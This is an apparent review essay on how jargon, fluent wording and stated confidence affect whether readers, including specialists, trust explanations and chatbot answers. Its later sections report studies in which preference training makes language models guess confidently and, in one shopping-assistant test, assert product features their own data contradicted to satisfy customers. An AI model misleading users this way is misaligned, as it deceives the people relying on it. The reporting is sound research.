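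Readers may also find an explanation with jargon more satisfying because they think its writer is an expert. For example, they may assume that someone who writes "base excision repair" is a biologist. To test this, Cruz and Lombrozo asked participants how much expertise the source had. Jargon made the source seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations. But it didn't make the complete explanations more satisfying, as it should have if perceived expertise were the reason for the effect.

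This is a fair argument that expertise isn't the only cause, but expertise could still contribute. Jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones. It also reduced comprehensibility more for complete explanations, at least when Cruz and Lombrozo added it to the plain text, as the table shows. Jargon might help a complete explanation by making it seem to come from an expert and hurt it equally by making it harder to follow, so it would appear to have no effect.

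A satisfying explanation can also improve people's opinion of the expert who gives it. *The Message or the Messenger* describes three studies in which mock jurors judged an expert witness's testimony. The witness's education, experience and gender had little effect on how satisfying jurors found the explanation. In the third study, jurors heard either a more or a less satisfying explanation of the same conclusion. Those who heard the more satisfying one thought the witness had more expertise, and jurors who credited the witness with more expertise were more likely to reach a verdict in line with the testimony.

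People want an adviser to be honest and to mean well, so sounding like an expert is not enough to be trusted. Zimmermann and Jucks (2018), in *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums*, had 98 people in Germany, mostly students, read ten posts about nutrition myths. The researchers described every post's writer as an expert. Half of the posts used Greek and Latin terms and more complex sentence structure, and the other half used everyday equivalents, such as "blood pressure-lowering" for "antihypertensive". Jargon made the writers seem more competent, but also less honest and less concerned for others.

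These effects seem to have cancelled out when participants judged the information itself. On a five-point scale, its credibility averaged 2.97 with jargon and 2.99 without. Information with jargon was rated slightly more credible than information in everyday words in a forum for medical professionals (3.05 against 2.97), and slightly less credible in one for patients (2.90 against 3.00). The evidence that the forum made a difference is weak, and would not pass the usual two-sided test.

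In several other studies, people trusted plain language more. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* cites an experiment by Thon and Jucks in which people trusted authors who wrote "heart attack" more than those who wrote "myocardial infarction", and found their information more credible. *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which AI-written summaries of research were simpler than the researchers' own and made the scientists seem more trustworthy.

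In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) found that avoiding jargon made authors seem more honest and benevolent to the 1,192 participants. They did not find that it made authors seem less expert or readers too sure of their own judgment, which are two worries about plain writing. Ease of reading helped to explain how jargon affected authors' credibility.

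Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They had 1,467 lay readers rate summaries that varied independently in how scientific they sounded and how easy they were to read. Readers rated both the text and its author as more trustworthy when the style was more scientific, but ease of reading made no difference. A scientific style involves more than technical terms, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but their findings conflict on whether ease of reading affects trust in this kind of text.

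### Long words that add nothing

Technical terms serve a purpose, unlike the needlessly long words that Oppenheimer (2006) studied in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. Of the 110 Stanford undergraduates he surveyed, 86% admitted that they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

In his first experiment, he took extracts from applications to graduate school and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. Students then decided whether to admit each applicant and rated how sure they were. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission), the originals averaged 0.67 and the long-word versions −2.1. Versions with a third of those words replaced averaged in between.

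A thesaurus often picks slightly wrong words, which could have lowered the ratings by itself. Oppenheimer therefore did the reverse with a sociology dissertation abstract, replacing long words with short ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original, although the replacement was just as mechanical. In another experiment, readers of a simpler translation of Descartes rated his intelligence higher than readers of a more complex one did, with averages of 6.5 and 5.6.

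Two further experiments suggest that difficulty of reading was at least partly responsible. Readers rated the author as less intelligent when the font was awkward. But they gave a higher rating, 5.0 instead of 4.0, when the pages were printed with too little toner, presumably because they saw why the text was hard to read and overcorrected. The experiments had only 27 to 85 students each, and the differences for Descartes and the awkward font are significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. The results are reasonable evidence that padding doesn't impress educated readers, but they don't measure precisely how much harm it does.

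### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in what the researchers changed and what they asked. Oppenheimer replaced plain words with longer ones in texts that had no obvious gaps. Thon and Jucks also replaced terms with synonyms. Cruz and Lombrozo's results agree with these studies, since they found that replacing plain words with jargon makes minimal and complete explanations less satisfying. Jargon helps mainly when an explanation is missing something, and it helps most when the plain words are kept alongside it.

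Whether a study finds jargon good or bad also depends on which effects it measures. The same word can make a text harder to understand, make its author seem more competent and less kind, and make its explanation more satisfying.

Some studies measured how jargon affects readers' attitudes to the subject. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) had 650 people read about new technologies. Jargon made the text harder to process, which in turn made readers more resistant to persuasion, more aware of risks and less supportive of the technologies. Definitions may not help much. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, readers who could hold the mouse over a term to see it in plain words found the text no easier than readers who had no definitions.

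Readers may also judge jargon differently depending on who uses it. In *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication*, American listeners found jargon harder to process from both a native speaker and a speaker with a Hispanic accent, but it reduced only the accented speaker's credibility. A chatbot's written answer has no accent, so readers might forgive its jargon as they would a native speaker's, but the experiment did not test responses to machines.

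### What might change for specialists

These experiments tested lay readers, and Zimmermann and Jucks excluded people who had studied medicine or nutrition. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that better informed or more sceptical people might respond differently, because the effect probably depends on readers assuming that the jargon is genuine and relevant.

One hypothesis is that jargon persuades specialists more than lay readers because specialists already know the terms. Oppenheimer points out that specialists may even take the absence of jargon as a sign that the writer is an outsider. Technical terms could therefore make an explanation easier to read and seem more complete to specialists, whereas lay readers would find it harder to read even though it seems more complete.

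On the other hand, a specialist can see when a term explains nothing. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot why some patients need less apixaban, and it answers that they have "altered pharmacokinetics". Pharmacokinetics is what the body does to a drug, so the answer means only that these patients' bodies handle the drug differently. A lay reader may take this for a reason, but the pharmacist should notice that it leaves out what has changed. An answer of "reduced renal clearance" would identify the change, which is that the kidneys are removing less of the drug.

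Knowing what a term means may not stop it from making an explanation more satisfying, though. *Tautological formal explanations* (Aslanov and Guerra, 2023) gave about 50 students in Chile and 50 in Russia explanations such as "Alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen", which only repeats the claim, since a carcinogen is by definition something that promotes cancer. Students still found these explanations more satisfying than ones that repeated the claim openly ("because it is a substance that promotes cancer"), by 0.9 points out of 7 in Chile and 1.9 in Russia. They were more satisfied still with a real explanation, that the products of alcohol damage DNA. The study found no clear difference between students who could pick out the right definition and those who couldn't, but by its own estimate, its experiments had only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed.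 Picking a definition from three options also takes much less knowledge than a professional has.

Specialist knowledge could even help hide a gap in an explanation. To a cancer biologist, "base excision repair" suggests that DNA damage is involved, and she can supply the remaining steps from memory. The explanation may then seem complete because she has completed it, and she may credit the chatbot with reasoning it never provided. This would be harmless if the term were correct, but if the chatbot had named the wrong process, her knowledge could make the mistake look plausible.

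Cruz and Lombrozo also suspect that language models might use jargon by default, because developers gear them towards explanations that people find engaging. That would make it more important to know which of these effects is stronger in specialists. An experimenter could ask specialists to rate how satisfying they find circular and complete explanations from their own field, with and without jargon. If jargon mainly makes reading easier, it should make both types of explanation more satisfying. If it mainly hides gaps, it should improve ratings only for the circular ones. If specialists notice when terms are empty, jargon should not make circular explanations more satisfying. The closest existing tests are experiments in which people with different amounts of training judged explanations containing irrelevant neuroscience.

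## Whether knowing the field protects a reader

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation gave a cause, people's trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, like the circular explanations in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments. Some versions of each also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

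Novices, students and experts all preferred the good explanations. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. It narrowed the gap between good and bad explanations for experts too, but only because they found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience added.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the study online with 430 people, ranging from people without a high school diploma to 51 postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Each person rated up to four explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. Irrelevant neuroscience again appealed to people with less expertise, and its appeal shrank as expertise rose. In their statistical model, irrelevant neuroscience multiplied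 the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 for people without a diploma and cut them by about 40% for the most expert group. Both figures depend on the assumption that each step on the six-level expertise scale makes the same difference.

Expertise did not clearly help people tell good explanations from bad ones. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and Väth and colleagues found no significant sign that the gap grew with expertise. Some experienced academics gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that explained nothing. If we treat the ratings like yes-or-no judgments, the neuroscience shifted only less expert readers' criterion, or threshold for calling an explanation good, but experts had no clear advantage in sensitivity, the ability to tell good from bad.

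The reason may be a lack of data, since only 84 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in the field, and the team had planned to recruit 1,000 people in all. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations at 1.53 on average and bad ones at −0.66, a gap three times as wide.

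The effect that expertise would protect against may also be small. Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found that neuroscience had only a mild effect on lay readers. Across three preregistered studies in *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) could not reproduce the general preference for explanations with jargon from a more basic science.

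Even a little scientific training may be enough to resist the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience. From 2008 to 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates in Göttingen each rated one of four versions of an explanation of the "curse of knowledge" on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, and the bad explanation averaged close to zero either way. However, the students gave their ratings during a class on clear science communication, which may have primed them to dislike padding.

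### Specific details, true and false

Irrelevant neuroscience distracts readers but isn't false. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowledge also helps people deal with false details. They recruited 100 people online to describe pictures on topics such as basketball and Greek mythology and take a quiz on each topic. Another 160 people then read two people's descriptions of the same pictures and guessed which person had done better in the quiz. These evaluators also took quizzes.

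The descriptions had a median length of only seven words, but evaluators chose correctly 65% of the time after reading one from each person and 74% after reading twelve. Even someone who had seen the results of half the quiz could have predicted the other half only 79% of the time.

People who knew more gave more specific details, and evaluators gave them credit for it. But a specific detail can be wrong. One person correctly identified a picture of Stephen King and then added that he wrote *Jurassic Park*, which is by Michael Crichton. The table shows how one additional specific statement changed the odds that an evaluator would choose its writer. These changes are calculated from the weights that Bower and colleagues estimated.

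| Evaluator's own quiz score | One more true statement | One more false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +38% | +15% |
| 75% | +38% | +5% |
| 90% | +38% | 0% |

The first column is constant because the statistical model allows knowledge to change only how evaluators treat false statements. Evaluators with little knowledge gave a false detail almost half as much weight as a true one. Bower and colleagues say knowledgeable evaluators penalized false details, but on these figures the penalty only canceled the credit for being specific. This was about right, because a false detail in this experiment was almost no evidence either way of how much its writer knew.

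This study is the best evidence here that knowledge raises sensitivity. Knowing the topic lets a reader notice that a statement is false, not only that it is specific. The overall benefit was modest, with a correlation of 0.23 between evaluators' knowledge and their success at the task. Only about 14% of the specific statements were false, so evaluators had few chances to catch an error. The evaluators were also online workers with a knowledge of trivia, and they were judging people rather than deciding whether to act on a claim.

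### Whether readers consult what they know

A pharmacist who knows the two-out-of-three rule for apixaban will catch the chatbot's mistake only if she recalls the rule as she reads. Psychologists long assumed that people would recall what they know in such cases, so repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" should have no effect on anyone who knows that the Pacific is larger.

Earlier comparisons of people with more and less expertise, including those by Srull (1983) and Arkes and colleagues (1989), gave mixed results. They also did not isolate knowledge of particular facts, since an expert does not know every fact in a subject. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, therefore compared facts that people knew with facts that they did not. One experiment used general norms to decide what people knew, and another tested each participant's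 own knowledge. In both experiments, repetition made statements seem truer, even when people knew better.

They then used a type of model called a multinomial processing tree to ask what happens first. The model splits each judgment into steps and gives each step a probability. K is the chance that the reader retrieves the relevant fact, F is the chance that ease of reading settles the matter, and G is the chance that she guesses "true" if neither helps. If she consults her knowledge first, the chance that she calls a false statement true is

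(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If ease comes first, she searches her memory only when the statement does not feel easy to read, and the chance is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The table shows how often she would accept a false statement if repetition raised F from 0.1 to 0.3 and she guessed "true" half the time.

| | Knowledge first, new statement | Knowledge first, repeated | Ease first, new statement | Ease first, repeated |
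|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never knows the fact (K = 0) | 55% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| She usually retrieves it (K = 0.9) | 5.5% | 6.5% | 14.5% | 33.5% |

The two accounts predict different responses only when the reader knows that the statement is false. For true statements, both formulas reduce to 1 − (1 − K)(1 − F)(1 − G), so we can't find out which account is right by testing readers on true statements, even well-known ones.

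Fazio and colleagues found that their data better fitted the ease-first model, in which people can accept a claim because it is easy to process, without consulting what they know. If experts judge claims this way, a fluent answer could lead them to accept a mistake without checking it against their own knowledge.

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model. The original version of that model could not separate the effect of ease from guessing, because different combinations of the two gave the same predictions. It also assumed that people recognize a falsehood as readily as a truth. A true statement directly matches what a reader remembers, but to reject the claim that nocturnal animals sleep at night, the reader has to remember that they sleep during the day and then notice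 the conflict.

When Shechter and Klauer corrected both problems, the two models did about equally well on seven existing data sets. Many of the "known" falsehoods in the earlier work may also not have been well known. Under the general norms that Fazio and colleagues used, a falsehood counted as known if 60% of people had answered correctly. Their individual test showed people the true and false versions side by side, which is easier than judging a false statement alone. A chatbot user usually has the harder task, because she sees a wrong dose without the right one next to it.

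Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obviously implausible ones. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the ease-first model did not.

The second experiment gave 126 students in Germany a hint before each statement. Some hints were helpful and others were irrelevant. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", the helpful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful hints made students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not measurably reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, although this time it also failed the usual test of fit. The results support the claim that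 knowledge dominates these judgments, but not the claim that making knowledge easier to retrieve removes the effect of ease.

The reader might instead combine her knowledge and the statement's ease into a single impression of how true it seems, without consulting either first. Repetition would then raise every impression by the same amount, but an implausible statement would start so low that it would rarely reach her cut-off for calling it true. The effect would therefore be smaller for implausible falsehoods, as in the first experiment, even if knowledge did nothing to block the influence of ease. Shechter and Klauer did not test this account against the other two.

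Prior knowledge does not fully protect people from the illusory truth effect. Udry and Barber (2024) conclude in their review, *The illusory truth effect*, that repetition increases belief even in claims that are implausible or contradict what people already know. Encouraging people to try harder may not help. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a cue meant to motivate participants made no difference, even when they had the relevant knowledge.

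Prompting people to use their knowledge at the right moment seems to work better. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which Nadia Brashier and colleagues asked people to focus on accuracy. Using their own knowledge to check a false claim could keep people from believing it when they saw it again. This suggests that a specialist who skims an answer may be less protected than her knowledge would allow.

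### Feeling expert

Specialists can also misjudge what they know. In 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of them invented, such as "annualized credit". People who considered themselves more knowledgeable were more likely to claim to know the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for actual knowledge.

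People who felt knowledgeable about biology claimed to know invented biological terms in particular. The pattern persisted when the researchers warned participants that some terms did not exist. In another experiment, people who took an easy geography quiz felt more expert than those who took a hard one, and they were then more likely to say they knew of American towns that do not exist.

The experiment tested whether people claimed to know terms, not whether they believed false statements containing them, and most participants were not specialists. The easy quiz changed participants' sense of their own expertise without teaching them anything, so the experiment is best read as evidence about confidence. In signal detection terms, feeling expert lowers the criterion for saying "I know this", while real knowledge raises sensitivity. Professional training probably does both, so studies that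 compare professionals with lay people can't easily separate the two effects.

Formal training can leave people overconfident about their own subject. Väth and colleagues cite work by Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil, who found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied. Fisher and Keil attribute this to people remembering that they once understood something without realizing how much of the detail they have forgotten. A pharmacist who learned about a rare drug ten years ago may feel she recognizes an answer about it, even though she could not have produced that answer herself.

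The best-known demonstration that professionals will accept nonsense is the "Dr Fox" lecture, which Donald Naftulin and colleagues reported in 1973. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in the education of physicians. He spoke with warmth and humour, but they had coached him to fill the talk with invented words, contradictions and irrelevant remarks. The 55 people who heard him, live or on video, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. Most gave favourable answers on a questionnaire, and many said the lecture had stimulated their thinking.

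The study doesn't show that style fooled experts into believing false content. No group heard the same actor give a sound lecture or heard the same nonsense delivered dully, so we can't tell how much his manner mattered. His false credentials also gave the audience a reason to be charitable. The questionnaire asked mainly about the quality of the lecture, not whether particular statements were true, and people tend to answer such questions politely.

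In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed students the original video of the Dr. Fox lecture and also asked whether they had learned anything. The students enjoyed the lecture, as the first audiences had, but did not believe they had learned from it, so enjoyment is a poor measure of trust. The 1973 audience were also professionals from other fields who had little reason to know game theory, so the lecture is a better test of how specialists react outside their speciality than within it.

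### One subfield away

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. An expert can judge a colleague's claims by comparing them with her own beliefs. A novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to do this.

Goldman notes that there are degrees of both expertise and novicehood. He also distinguishes two reasons a novice may be unable to assess a statement: she may not understand its vocabulary, or she may understand it fully and still have no way of knowing whether it is true. Lay people often face both problems, while a specialist one subfield away mainly faces the second.

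A pharmacist who works in cardiology might ask a chatbot how to reduce the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a patient with liver disease. She knows what bilirubin and clearance are, and she can follow the reasoning. But if the chatbot gives the wrong bilirubin level for halving the dose, she may not remember anything that contradicts it. She is a novice about that number, even though she would count as an expert by her degree, job title or years of experience.

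The pharmacist may be worse off than a lay reader in one respect. Jargon can prompt lay readers to consult an expert, as it did in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, but the pharmacist understands every word and may mistake that for being able to judge the answer. None of the studies here tested this directly, but it would fit the evidence that people who see themselves as experts claim knowledge they don't have.

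Goldman thinks novices can sometimes judge experts reasonably by how they argue. If one expert rebuts every point a rival makes and the rival never has a reply, the novice has some reason to believe the first expert, even though she can't assess the rebuttals herself. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have what he calls "stylistic polish" without superior knowledge. He adds, citing the legal scholar Scott Brewer, that a convincing manner is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it.

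Such signs can still be useful with human authors. Bower and colleagues cite a study by Toma and D'Angelo in which people could tell doctors' online advice from lay people's, using longer words as a sign of expertise. A language model's wording is a much weaker guide, so a pharmacist with a question outside her speciality is unlikely to learn much by judging the model's answer as a novice would.

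### What reconciles the findings

Most of these results make sense if expertise protects people only on the specific facts they know. In Bower's experiment, knowledgeable evaluators could recognize particular false details. Shechter and Klauer found the weakest effect of repetition on claims that participants could easily tell were false. The Dr Fox audience, by contrast, had training but probably not in the lecture's subject.

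In the knowledge-first model, the effect of ease on how often a reader accepts a false claim is proportional to 1 − K, where K is the chance that she retrieves the relevant fact. If the pharmacist retrieves the apixaban rule 95% of the time, smooth wording has only 5% of the effect it would have on someone who knew nothing about the rule. If she retrieves the right chemotherapy threshold 20% of the time, it has 80% of that effect. An average over both questions would wrongly describe her as moderately protected on each.

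If readers respond to how easily a claim reads before they draw on what they know, or if ease and knowledge combine into one impression, a specialist's knowledge protects her less from the effect of wording, though it still prevents many errors. Specialists should be expected to have higher sensitivity in their own field, meaning that they are better at telling true claims from false ones. The dispute is over whether good wording lowers their criterion (how convincing a claim must seem before they accept it) as much as it lowers other people's.

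Counting errors alone can give the wrong answer about whether expertise protects a reader. Suppose that polished wording lowers everyone's criterion from 0 to −0.3. A reader with a sensitivity of 0.5 would go from accepting 40% of false claims to accepting 52%, while a specialist with a sensitivity of 3 would go from 7% to 12%. A researcher who looked only at these percentages might conclude that expertise had protected the specialist from the wording, even though it shifted her criterion as much as the other reader's.

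A better experiment would recruit pharmacists from two specialities, such as cardiology and oncology, and ask both groups to judge the same claims from both fields. Half of the claims would be false. Every claim, true or false, would appear in plain wording for some pharmacists and in polished technical wording for others. Each pharmacist would see both kinds of wording, because ease of reading seems to affect belief mainly when some claims are easier to read than others. Some weeks later, the researchers would test whether the pharmacists knew each fact, showing them one statement at a time rather than the true and false versions together.

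If knowledge blocks the effect of wording, polished wording should lower the criterion for facts the pharmacists don't know and leave it almost unchanged for facts they do. If knowledge only makes errors easier to spot, the criterion should fall by a similar amount for both, and the pharmacists should make fewer mistakes on the facts they know. A drop in sensitivity would mean that the wording had kept the pharmacists from noticing errors they would otherwise have caught. Comparing specialities would also show whether pharmacists rely more on wording just outside their own field, and whether they realize they have left it.

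## Which features of AI answers raise trust in them

In an experiment, the researcher decides how polished each claim is, whereas a chatbot's wording comes from its training. Two stages of that training shape its tone the most.

### How training shapes tone

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It learns many facts this way, but it also learns how a drug label or a legal opinion usually sounds. If it hasn't learned a drug's dose, the most likely words after "the recommended dose is" are still a number and a unit, because an admission of ignorance hardly ever follows those words in a drug label.

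In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest that next-word prediction also makes explanations one-sided. Once a model has stated an answer, the most likely continuation supports it, even if another answer was almost as probable. They compare this to people's tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. They did not test this conjecture.

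The second stage is preference training. People compare or rate several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Preference training makes models more useful, but it can reward confident guessing if raters miss errors.

Suppose that a rater gives 5 points to an answer that seems right, 1 point to an answer she knows is wrong, and 3 points to an honest "I don't know". The model has a 40% chance of guessing correctly, and the rater catches a share q of wrong answers. The average score for a confident guess is then

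5 − 4 × 0.6 × q = 5 − 2.4q

Guessing scores higher than honesty unless the rater catches at least 83% of errors. If the rater catches 30% of them, a guess scores 4.28 points on average.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that raters miss more errors in confident prose. They had several models summarize news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. One group of online workers rated the overall quality of each answer, and another marked specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, but factual errors lowered it much less.

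In a second round, the researchers secretly instructed the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of 300 answers to estimate the true error rates. Workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for authoritative answers. Workers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer in them, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

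Answers that seemed more assertive received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, but good answers may simply seem more assertive. The researchers who checked the answers also designed the experiment, so their counts are a reasonable but imperfect standard.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after preference training. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth. In the main test, a model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. The model's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't show either way. The table gives results for Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024.

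| What the model's data showed | Model claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the training, customers gave more than 80% of answers the top satisfaction rating, a large increase, even though the assistant had become much more likely to mislead them.

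The model had not simply become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about them and recorded the probability, p, that it gave to a statement being true. They then compared p with whether the model asserted the statement to the customer (y = 1) or denied it (y = 0). Their index of indifference to truth is

1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. The index is 0 if the model's assertions follow its own estimates perfectly and 1 if they have nothing to do with them. Training raised it by about 0.29. The estimates themselves suffered much less, so the model's replies concealed information that the model could have supplied.

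After training, statements that were literally true but misleading did the most damage to customers' purchases, followed by claims made without evidence. Flowery language that added nothing had no significant effect.

These results come from small models that the researchers trained purely for immediate satisfaction, which is harsher training than a developer would normally use. In a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios, the same training increased each kind of bad wording by only 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shopping task. A language model labelled the answers, and people who labelled a sample of them agreed with each other only slightly.

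### Answers in the user's own words

Some of the technical vocabulary in an answer may come from the question. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much users and ChatGPT adopt each other's words, using real conversations in eight languages. The score for a given word is

P(reply uses the word | previous message used it) − P(reply uses the word)

In English, ChatGPT averaged 0.44 for repeating common nouns from the message it was answering, and its users averaged 0.14. If a noun appears in 2% of ChatGPT's replies overall, a score of 0.44 means that it appears in about 46% of replies to messages that used it. The nouns all had synonyms, so ChatGPT and its users could usually have chosen another word. People talking to other people scored between 0.10 and 0.13, about the same as ChatGPT's users.

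Part of the difference could arise because a model has to stay on the topic of the question it answers. But when people talked to each other on a technical support channel, those giving help adopted the other person's nouns no more than those asking for it. The data come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and cover the 100 most frequent nouns, so the results may differ for rarer technical terms.

Language models' habit of matching the other speaker's style seems to come mainly from next-word prediction. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models continue existing conversations and compared their replies with what people had originally said. The models often matched the other speaker's style more closely than people did. Models trained further to follow instructions generally matched it less than models trained only to predict text, although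 they repeated names from the previous message more often.

If technical terms follow the same pattern, a chatbot will probably use the term "anticoagulation" if a pharmacist's question does, and "blood thinners" if a patient's question does. Correct terms from a human adviser suggest that the adviser has had some training, but in a chatbot's answer they may reflect the pharmacist's own training.

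There is less evidence that matching a user's style raises trust. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) cites studies in which users found a chatbot more trustworthy when it matched their style, particularly users with a considerate, less involved way of talking. It also warns that shifts in style can look random or unstable and reduce trust. These studies concern conversational style in general, so they don't show whether specialists trust an answer more because it uses their profession's vocabulary.

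### Length and stated confidence

Chatbot users normally see only the text of an answer, not the probability the model assigns to it. Steyvers and colleagues compared that probability with the confidence of people who read the text. Their 301 participants lived in the United States and mostly lacked specialist knowledge of the topics. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered questions from a large set of exam questions, and GPT-4o answered questions from a trivia collection.

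They measured calibration error and the calibration gap. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. If a reader is 90% confident in 20 answers and 60% confident in another 20, and 12 in each group are right, her error is 0.30 for the first group and zero for the second, or 0.15 overall. The calibration gap is the difference between readers' calibration error and the model's.

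The other measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who separates the two perfectly. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's score and the readers' score.

Both gaps were large when 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, but readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, these scores correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for readers. On the exam questions, readers were poorly calibrated mainly because they were too confident.

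Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' confidence would vary widely, and the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants used to better performance would expect too much. The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, because a general belief that chatbots are usually right would raise confidence in all answers equally.

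In the next experiment, 179 other participants saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each answer also stated whether the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Readers' confidence closely followed the model's stated confidence and also rose with the length of the explanation. However, long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

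The added trust in longer answers looks inflated, but the extra words carried content, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the reasons a longer text can hold. Changing the stated confidence also changed the content. For example, when GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure of a correct answer about colliding carts, it added a spurious doubt about their direction.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where it already did, such as those for a low-probability answer with an unsure explanation. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This result is a simulation from existing ratings, because no participant used a system that worked this way throughout.

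Recognizing more of the model's doubtful answers didn't help participants answer the exam questions better, because they didn't know what to answer instead. Across the exam experiments, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning might help a specialist more, because she is more likely to know the right answer or where to find it.

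Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable did not do clearly better. Among those who read GPT-3.5's answers, participants who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had a discrimination score of 0.60, against 0.58 for the others, with no good evidence of a real difference. Calibration error was 0.29 in both groups. This fits the earlier evidence that feeling expert and being expert have different effects, although too few participants here had real expertise to compare the two.

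### Confidence in other languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) separated tone from content more fully by showing bilingual participants a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each did this for 30 questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each of those three languages.

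Participants relied on about 65% of answers that opened with strong wording, such as "It's definitely", without seeing the answer itself. People tend to rely even more on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is". A chatbot can therefore seem certain without saying that it is, as in the false sentence about apixaban, which is a plain statement. Earlier work found that models seldom express doubt unless a user asks them to.

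The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer exam questions with some expression of confidence, and counted how often its strongly worded answers were wrong. They multiplied this error rate by the rate at which people relied on strongly worded answers.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
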